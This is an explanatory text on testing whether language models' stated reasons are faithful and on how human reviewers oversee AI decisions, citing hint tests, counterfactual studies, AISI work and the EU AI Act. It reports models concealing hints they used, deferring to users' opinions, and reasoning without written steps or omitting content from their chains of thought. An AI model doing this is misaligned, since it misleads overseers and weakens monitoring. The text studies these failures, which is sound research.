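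The training also carried over to a different task, in which a user gave an opinion about a moral dilemma and the model was asked whether its verdict would have changed without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of those where it had not. The larger model learned to rank the cases better but still nearly always answered no, and it answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

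A model might succeed at this because it has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that no outsider has. Or it might only have learned from the examples how it tends to behave. To distinguish these explanations, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, and then did the same with data about Llama. They found no evidence of privileged access, because neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it.

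*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. After training to answer questions about its own behaviour, partly on data made by CHIVE's method, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.907 on the same kind of scale at detecting things like flattery and cheating in its own responses. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. But another outside model that only read the responses scored 0.828 without that training, so something other than a lack of inside information may have held the two larger models back. Qwen3.6-27B also had to recognise what it had just done, which is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit.

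Karvonen and colleagues had less success when they trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. They gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

Running a model on edited prompts can show that its stated reason for a choice is wrong. Qwen3-8B, with its chain of thought switched on, was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

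## Testing the reasons a model gives for itself

Moving *Phineas and Ferb* to the end of a list showed that Qwen3-8B's stated reason for choosing it was wrong. Investigators can test other stated reasons in a similar way. A self-explanation, the reasons a language model gives for its own output, may come after the answer or before it, as a chain of thought. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model generates each piece of text from everything written so far. But both kinds of self-explanation are further outputs of the black box and need checking.

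### The hint test

The hint test adds a known influence to the prompt and then looks for it in the stated reasons.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Select the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the model's reasons in those cases mention the cue's influence.

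Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for modern language models in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it.

Researchers have since tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Some reasoning models have written "I don't see any hints in this question" while giving the hinted answer.

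In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tested a newer reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b. Their cues changed its answers to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time. They had a second model read each chain of thought and predict what the answer would have been without the cue. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the second model detected only 12% of the cases in which the cue had changed the answer.

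The result of such a test can depend on the scoring rule. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The model answered no, but it answered yes when the prompt left out her opinion. In its chain of thought, the model mentioned her opinion but justified the answer by calling the matter minor. This would pass a rule that requires only a mention of the cue, here her opinion, but fail one that requires the model to give the cue as a cause of its answer.

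A model's answers can also vary randomly between runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. Suppose a model picks option B in 30% of runs without a hint and in 65% with one. If its first answer was something else, a second run without the hint would still give B 30% of the time. Nearly half of the apparent switches to B (30 out of 65) would have happened without the hint, and reasons that leave it out may be accurate in those cases.

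*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection has some force, because leaving out one influence is less serious than describing steps that played no part in the answer. But the omission still matters to anyone reading the reasons to find out whether a model is flattering its user.

The test also stops working if models stop following hints, because there are then no switched answers to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. The 35% rate for gpt-oss-120b suggests the problem does not yet affect every model.

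### Scoring reasons by the predictions they allow

Counterfactual simulatability doesn't depend on tricking the model. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answers to altered versions, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues turn the improvement into a score:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

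A score of 1 means the explanation removed every error, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

Suppose the toy lender gave reasons for its decisions. It approves an applicant with a high income, high debt and a favoured postcode. An observer then has to predict its decisions on the six applications that differ from this one in one or two features. The lender approves two of them. Without an explanation, the observer assumes the lender will approve all six, and gets two right. If the lender gives a reason, the observer treats it as the lender's rule.

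| Stated reason for the approval | Correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 5 of 6 | 0.75 |
| Favoured postcode | 3 of 6 | 0.25 |
| High income, plus low debt or a favoured postcode | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| High debt, as evidence of experience with credit | 1 of 6 | −0.25 |

The applicant would have been refused without the high income, and also without the favoured postcode, so both reasons are true. They get different scores because income matters in more of the six applications. If the observer had to predict only what happens when the postcode changes, the postcode would score 1 and income 0. A simulatability score therefore depends on which altered inputs the investigator chose.

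### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model can also explain its answer with a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have led it to a different answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, checked such explanations on three prediction tasks. In one, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find the smallest change that altered its answer.

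Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. When asked only for a change that would reverse their prediction, the models nearly always named one that worked, including in 97% of their suggestions on the income task. But many of the changes were far larger than necessary. When o3 was asked how a house would need to differ for its predicted price to exceed $1.5 million, it described the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This answer is correct, but it reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

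When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of suggestions that reversed the prediction fell to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time.

The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations for the failures. The reasoning models could compare the sizes of changes almost perfectly, so poor arithmetic was not the cause. An unstable boundary was not the cause either, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions on the income question failed under all 50 rewordings. In 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no case where the model explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It often discussed the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own answer raised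 its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

The tasks were deliberately simple, with two to four features each. The researchers expect models to do worse on realistic inputs, where the smallest change is harder to find.

### Whether the reasons help an observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2026 study. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. To avoid medically impossible patients, the altered questions used other real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers.

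Explanations from all 18 models improved the observers' predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Simulatability scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. The conclusion was the same for chains of thought as for explanations written for the user.

The benefit varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

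In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The small models did worst. Some errors were unavoidable because a model's answers vary between runs, but that variation explains only part of the shortfall. An observer that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 78%, while observers given its explanations scored 36%.

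The observers in that study were all language models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. The original questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, required some background knowledge. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised the participants' accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but confidence still rose far more than accuracy.

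Explanations helped language models in the same study much more, by about 15 percentage points for a strong observer and 30 for a weak one. The model observer's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so its results are a poor guide to what people learn from an explanation. People did best when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question. They sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer.

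### How both findings can be true

A model's explanations can help observers predict its answers even when the model misjudges which edits would change them, because predicting an answer often requires less precision. Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old earns less than $50,000 and gives limited education as the reason. An observer can then predict that the answer will change for someone with a doctorate and stay the same for someone who left school early. For many such predictions, it is enough to know the direction in which education affects the answer.

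To name the smallest change that would work, the model must also identify the exact level of education at which its answer changes. If that level is a master's degree and the model suggests a bachelor's, its advice is wrong even though its general reason was right. The studies also used different generations of models, so part of the difference in results may reflect progress. But the 2025 study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at this task.

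A model's explanation of its own decisions is a reasonable source of hypotheses about what influences them. It is much weaker evidence that a particular change to the input will alter a decision. To test this, running the altered input is easier and more reliable than asking the model.

### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

A model's explanation of itself may be helpful but contain only what another model could have supplied. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, including a drop from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. But the replacement explanations still provided around 90% of the benefit to observers,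 so most of that benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself.

Much of the debate goes back to *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own responses to prompts, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so general ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other did. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% with more examples, so a lack of training data doesn't explain the gap either.

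*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such a gap could come from inherent differences between the two models instead of introspection. Binder and colleagues suggest that, to predict the second character of its response, a model may internally compute the response and then read off the character. Another model would compute a different response. This mechanism would also explain why the trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of a response or the name of a story's main character, since a model cannot compute a long response in advance.

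The advantage also disappeared on a task similar to the hint test, which was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a model had a large advantage in predicting its own behavior on a similar task. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama is about the same size as Qwen, whereas Binder and colleagues used a stronger outside model. Qwen also had an advantage on the second part because it could predict its answer without the hint just by answering the question.

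Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half. Yet in Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE study, the same untrained model always answered yes to a similar question about a user's opinion. Without training, the model's reports about itself seem to depend more on how the question is asked than on what influenced the answer.

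Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that how similar the explaining model is to the target matters more than whether they are the same model. They trained several models to describe what patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations stood for. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, which is not a significant difference. Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70.3.

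Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but that their performance does not carry over easily between tasks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model could correctly report its sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its text is), but an outside model did just as well from the prompt and the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

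The positive results are strongest for short answers that a model can compute internally. Karvonen and colleagues used prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations and found no such advantage. Asking a model to explain a long piece of work is closer to their setup than to the short-answer tests.

### Training for more faithful reasons

Developers can try to train models to report more reliably what influenced them. For cases in which their reader model had failed to predict the answer without the cue, Hase and Potts had gpt-oss-120b rewrite its own chain of thought to state the cue's influence. They then trained the model towards the successful rewrites and away from the originals. In the donut example, the trained model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see that it did. It first argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with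 your perspective" and answered no.

For cues, the method worked well. On the questions about whether one sentence implies another, the share of cue-driven answers that the reader detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. To summarise both kinds of error, Hase and Potts used

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A reader that never suspects the cue scores zero. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four question sets, and much of the gain carried over to cues not used in training. Describing the test in the prompt also helped, but much less.

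The training helped far less on general questions, where Hase and Potts altered the question itself, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different object. The reader's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning text. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy did not improve.

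Rewriting succeeded almost every time for cues but only 70% to 80% of the time for general questions, even after ten attempts. This is likely because a cue gives the model one known influence to report, while a general question may depend on many facts that a short chain of thought doesn't mention. Hase and Potts trained separate models on the two kinds of question and found no transfer between them.

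The training also worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. For another model, Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues favouring an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A developer who trains a model to report flattery cannot assume that it will also report other influences.

### Reasoning that never appears in text

All these tests need written reasons to examine, but models are becoming able to solve harder problems without writing any working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its researchers gave models mathematics problems and measured how difficult a problem each could solve without written steps. According to a news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved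 problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems any earlier model solved.

If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, at least some of its reasoning must appear in the text. Once it can solve the problem without writing them out, its chain of thought could omit steps that mattered and the answer could still be right. Adding hints or altering the question would still show what the answer depended on.

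AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without being told to.

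## What a human reviewer sees and adds

A knowledgeable person can sometimes recognise a wrong answer even when the model's written reasons leave out what produced it. Many organisations therefore have someone check an AI system's work. What that person can learn about the system depends largely on when they check and what they are shown.

### Where a person can stand

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate from a switch. A person acts as a gate if nothing takes effect without their contribution, and as a switch if the system goes ahead by default but they can intervene. Suppose one lender's software sends a letter only after a loan officer clicks "approve", while another's sends it after ten minutes unless the officer objects. If neither officer acts, the first lender sends no letters and the second sends them all.

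In practice, people check AI systems from four main positions.

| Position | What the person sees | What they can do | What record results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | One case at a time, with the system's output and perhaps an explanation | Accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect | A verdict on every case, sometimes with reasons |
| Handling flagged cases | Only the cases that a rule, the system or a complaint has singled out | Decide those cases or pass them to someone senior | Verdicts on flagged cases, but nothing about the rest |
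| Sampling past decisions | A selection of finished cases, sometimes with their eventual outcomes | Correct some cases late, and change how the system works in future | An estimated error rate and a set of examples |
| Watching totals | Rates of approval, error or objection over weeks or months, perhaps by group | Restrict, retrain or suspend the system | Trends and alerts, but no verdict on any one case |

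People who sample past decisions or watch totals usually learn of a decision after it has taken effect, so they are not in the loop in the strict sense. Baum and Laux point out that the length of the delay doesn't determine whether a reviewer is in the loop. If a lender holds all its letters until someone has reviewed the day's decisions, that person can still stop a wrong one.

An organisation can fill several oversight positions at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist checks its findings for each patient and can overrule them, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs. The radiologist can correct one patient's report but cannot retrain the model, so the model will keep repeating a mistake unless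 the radiologist tells someone who can retrain it.

Approving each output gives the most control, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the slowest form of review and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy workload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or the system's weak spots. To find the weak spots, they wanted to know more about how the system graded, so they needed an explanation before they could review well.

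### Reasons, patterns and hypotheses

Suppose the toy lender employs a reviewer, who receives an application from someone with a high income, high debt and a favoured postcode. The lender scores it 0.7 and recommends approval. The reviewer agrees and writes, "The income is high enough to cover the debt." This may be a sensible reason and an honest account of why the reviewer agreed. But the lender would have scored the same application 0.4 and refused it with an ordinary postcode. The note does not mention the postcode, which the reviewer may not even have seen.

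The reviewer's reasons could not have influenced the score, because the lender calculated it before the reviewer saw the application. If the loan needs the reviewer's approval, the reasons help explain why it went ahead. Baum and Laux argue that if approval is not needed, a reviewer who chooses not to intervene certifies the output but has no causal effect on it. A lender that gives an applicant its reviewer's reasons may therefore truthfully explain why it stands by the decision without revealing why its system recommended it.

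A reviewer's judgement may also depend on the model. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that its predictions have shaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. If the clinician agrees with a prediction, that is weaker evidence than a second opinion from someone who has never used the system.

Reviewers can contribute more to an explanation by noticing patterns across cases. Over several months, the toy lender's reviewer might notice that applicants with high incomes and high debts get loans in some postcodes but not in others. This suggests that the output depends on postcode, although something else that varies with postcode could be responsible. The patterns a reviewer notices also depend on which cases they see. If a reviewer handles only refusals, the only high-income applicants they see would have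 high debt and an ordinary postcode. That reviewer would probably blame the debt and never learn that people with the same debt get loans in other postcodes.

The reviewer can then turn the pattern into a testable hypothesis. A colleague resubmits the approved application with only the postcode changed, and the score falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The lender now has a tested behavioural explanation. The altered application provides the evidence, but the lender might not have thought to change the postcode without the reviewer's suspicion. Expert observation alone can miss such a dependence, as it did with Clever Hans.

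### When most objections are mistaken

A reviewer who is much better than chance at recognising errors can still make a system's decisions worse. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes/no decisions, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer objects to half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. If every objection reverses the decision, the reviewer corrects 100 errors but introduces 490, raising the total from 200 to 590.

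| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the system | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer objects | 100 | 490 | 590 |
| Reviewer accepts | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |

Reversing every decision the reviewer objects to would correct 100 errors and create 490 new ones. The 100 errors that the reviewer missed would remain, so the total would rise from 200 to 590. (It equals the number of objections only because the reviewer catches exactly half of the errors.)

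This reviewer is ten times as likely to object to a wrong decision as to a right one. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so only 17% of the objections are correct. Reversing every objection reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × m

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of wrong decisions to which the reviewer objects, and m is the share of right decisions to which the reviewer objects. With the rates above, the system would have to be wrong more than 9.1% of the time. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer must object to fewer than about 1% of the right decisions. These rates are only illustrative, and measuring them for real reviewers takes experiments with cases whose right answers are known.

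An organisation can make better use of a reviewer's objections by having a second reviewer check them before any decision is reversed. Suppose the second reviewer has the same rates as the first and judges independently. They would confirm 50 of the correct objections and about 25 of the mistaken ones, so reversing only the confirmed cases would lower the number of errors from 200 to about 175. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because a case that confuses one reviewer is likely to confuse another.

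It also helps to send reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. If the system flags 1,000 cases that contain 120 of the 200 errors, the first reviewer will object to 60 wrong decisions and 44 right ones. Reversing all 104 decisions lowers the number of errors from 200 to 184. However, the reviewer never sees the 80 errors among the other 9,000 cases.

Counting errors gives each one equal weight, but some are often more serious than others. A hospital might willingly order 490 unnecessary second scans to find 100 haemorrhages that its software had missed.

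### Changes that only totals reveal

Suppose the system's error rate gradually rises from 2% to 3%. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would then see 1.5 wrong decisions a day on average instead of one, and would object to only half of them. Nobody could distinguish this from ordinary daily variation. In 10,000 decisions from each period, however, the number of errors rises from 200 to 300. The two-proportion test used earlier for prompts gives z = 4.5 for this difference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Checking only 1,000 decisions from each period would typically find 20 errors and then 30, which gives z = 1.4 and could easily be chance.

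Someone still has to find out which decisions were wrong. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Tracking how often reviewers object can be a poor substitute. With the rates above, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% increases objections per 10,000 decisions only from 590 to 635, because most objections concern correct decisions. This difference is not statistically significant (z = 1.3), so the lender could miss a 50% increase in errors.

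Totals are also needed to detect unequal treatment. Gaube and colleagues note that people monitor fairness between groups across many decisions instead of one at a time. A loan officer who sees a single refusal cannot tell whether the lender refuses one group more often than another. But a total can hide a problem if errors rise in one district while falling in another. By the time a trend is clear, many people may already have received wrong decisions.

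### The case for human review

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three reasons why people expect human oversight to make AI decisions fairer. One of them, that a person can catch errors and bias, depends on the kind of arithmetic above. The other two would still apply if the reviewer caught few errors.

A reviewer can consider facts that the system never received. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a student who keeps failing exams. A teacher who talks to the student may learn that the student has an undiagnosed learning disability or has to care for siblings, and can then offer extra time or a different kind of assessment. Analyzing a grading system's inputs and outputs could not reveal these circumstances unless the inputs included them.

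Review also makes a person answerable for the result. An AI system cannot compensate people it harms, and penalties do not deter it. But naming someone as responsible achieves little if they could not have prevented the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to act.

People affected by a decision also need someone who can hear their objections and change the result. When the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, it gives that person the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision, as well as the right to an explanation discussed earlier.

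Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends not only on how a reviewer interacts with a machine but also on relationships between people, including those professionals have with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. An AI system's precise scores or convincing prose may make a professional less likely to ask a colleague for advice, and the professional may then lose some of the expertise needed to judge the system. The toy lender's postcode test also took two people, a reviewer who had the suspicion and a colleague who could resubmit the application. Banks's account is plausible because it draws on sociological research into how professionals develop expertise, but that research does not measure whether closer relationships lead to fewer wrong decisions.

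### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

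- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools are available
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
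- interrupt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. National Law Review reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The European Commission gives that date for the full roll-out of the Act.

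Article 14 calls for oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, without prescribing one position for the overseer. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without exercising judgement does not meet that standard, even though nothing happens without the click. A well-prepared person who monitors the system and intervenes only when necessary may provide better protection.

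The listed abilities do not expressly include submitting altered inputs, so an overseer could have all of them and still be unable to run the toy lender's postcode test. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes further in its non-binding guide by recommending counterfactuals to help overseers interpret outputs. For a system that grants social aid, it suggests showing officials how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families receive similar predictions.

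The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent overseers and keep logs for at least six months, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Reviewers can use the logs to sample past decisions, but six months is too short to learn whether most borrowers repay. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly meets people's expectations of oversight, because it has no provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long oversight should last.

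### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. It might search files, run code and send messages, asking its user for permission along the way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves the overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the user can no longer prevent it.

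*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers design agents weakens human oversight. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging every request as an expert would. The agent produces plans, reasoning text and commands faster than users can read them. Frequent requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

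Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, yet they still have to step in when something unusual happens. Training could make this worse if developers treat a tired user's approvals as a sign of good work, because the agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

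The evidence for these claims is uneven. Studies and developers' own reports support the claim that current agents overload the people who approve their actions. But much of the evidence for declining skills comes from people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, rather than from people overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, without documenting a case.

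Mitchell and colleagues also respond to several objections. To the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas users are expected to authorise an agent's actions while a plan is under way. They say better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and no interface can prevent fatigue if a session goes on too long. Others expect better-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would take, and that training on users' preferences can reward outputs that discourage scrutiny.

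One proposal is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which makes the two judgements more independent. Agents could also ask for permission only when a step has serious consequences, and present related changes together. Someone who benefits from an output should not approve it.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and AESIA recommends a similar test. An organisation could use such a test to estimate c, the share of wrong outputs that its reviewers object to, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse data about reviewers for surveillance or performance evaluation.

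Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works on its own. A company that bought an agent to save its employees' time has a reason to keep pauses for review short.

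## How well reviewers catch wrong outputs, and whether explanations help

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. Researchers measure both mistakes using cases with known answers, and often make the AI system give wrong outputs on purpose so that reviewers see enough errors. The choice of comparison also matters, because a doctor who uses an AI system may do better than doctors without it but worse than the system alone.

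*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical trials with very different results. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut scan-reading work by 44%. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access either overrode good answers from GPT-4 or never obtained them.

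### Doctors and a failing AI system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a reliable system starts to fail. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They were told the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had chosen its answers. About 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. In the last block, each recording also came with a picture of a different heart sound, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

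The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI in the first block and more accurate in the other three, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes. But in those three blocks they were less accurate than people working without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues could make that comparison because half the participants classified every recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first classifications did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings can't explain the decline.

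Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so participants could be right only by rejecting it. An accuracy of 58% means they ended up agreeing with a wrong answer 42% of the time. Some of this agreement would have happened anyway, because people also misjudge heart sounds on their own.

Only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without a prompt, that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although by then the system had given ten wrong answers in a row.

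Schlicker and colleagues list several reasons for caution. More than a third of the participants were still students, and the task was a small part of a diagnosis, done in a quiet room without a patient or a medical history. The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so the study can't separate their effects. Real failures are also likely to be less extreme, which could make them less harmful but harder to notice, especially for doctors short of time.

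### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker and colleagues found that, contrary to their expectation, asking reviewers to commit to their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a common remedy for automation bias, did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Individual scores varied so much that a gap this large in one block could be due to chance (t is about 1.75), so the experiment is stronger evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

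The result is still surprising because these participants often had the right answer and then changed it. Their confidence in their own first judgements had dropped by the third block, even though those judgements were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% made participants doubt themselves instead of the system.

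*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier experiments with more encouraging results. Green and Chen (2019) found that people made better decisions with an AI system if they made their own judgment first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar techniques reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked these techniques less. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people who judged first agreed with the AI less often.

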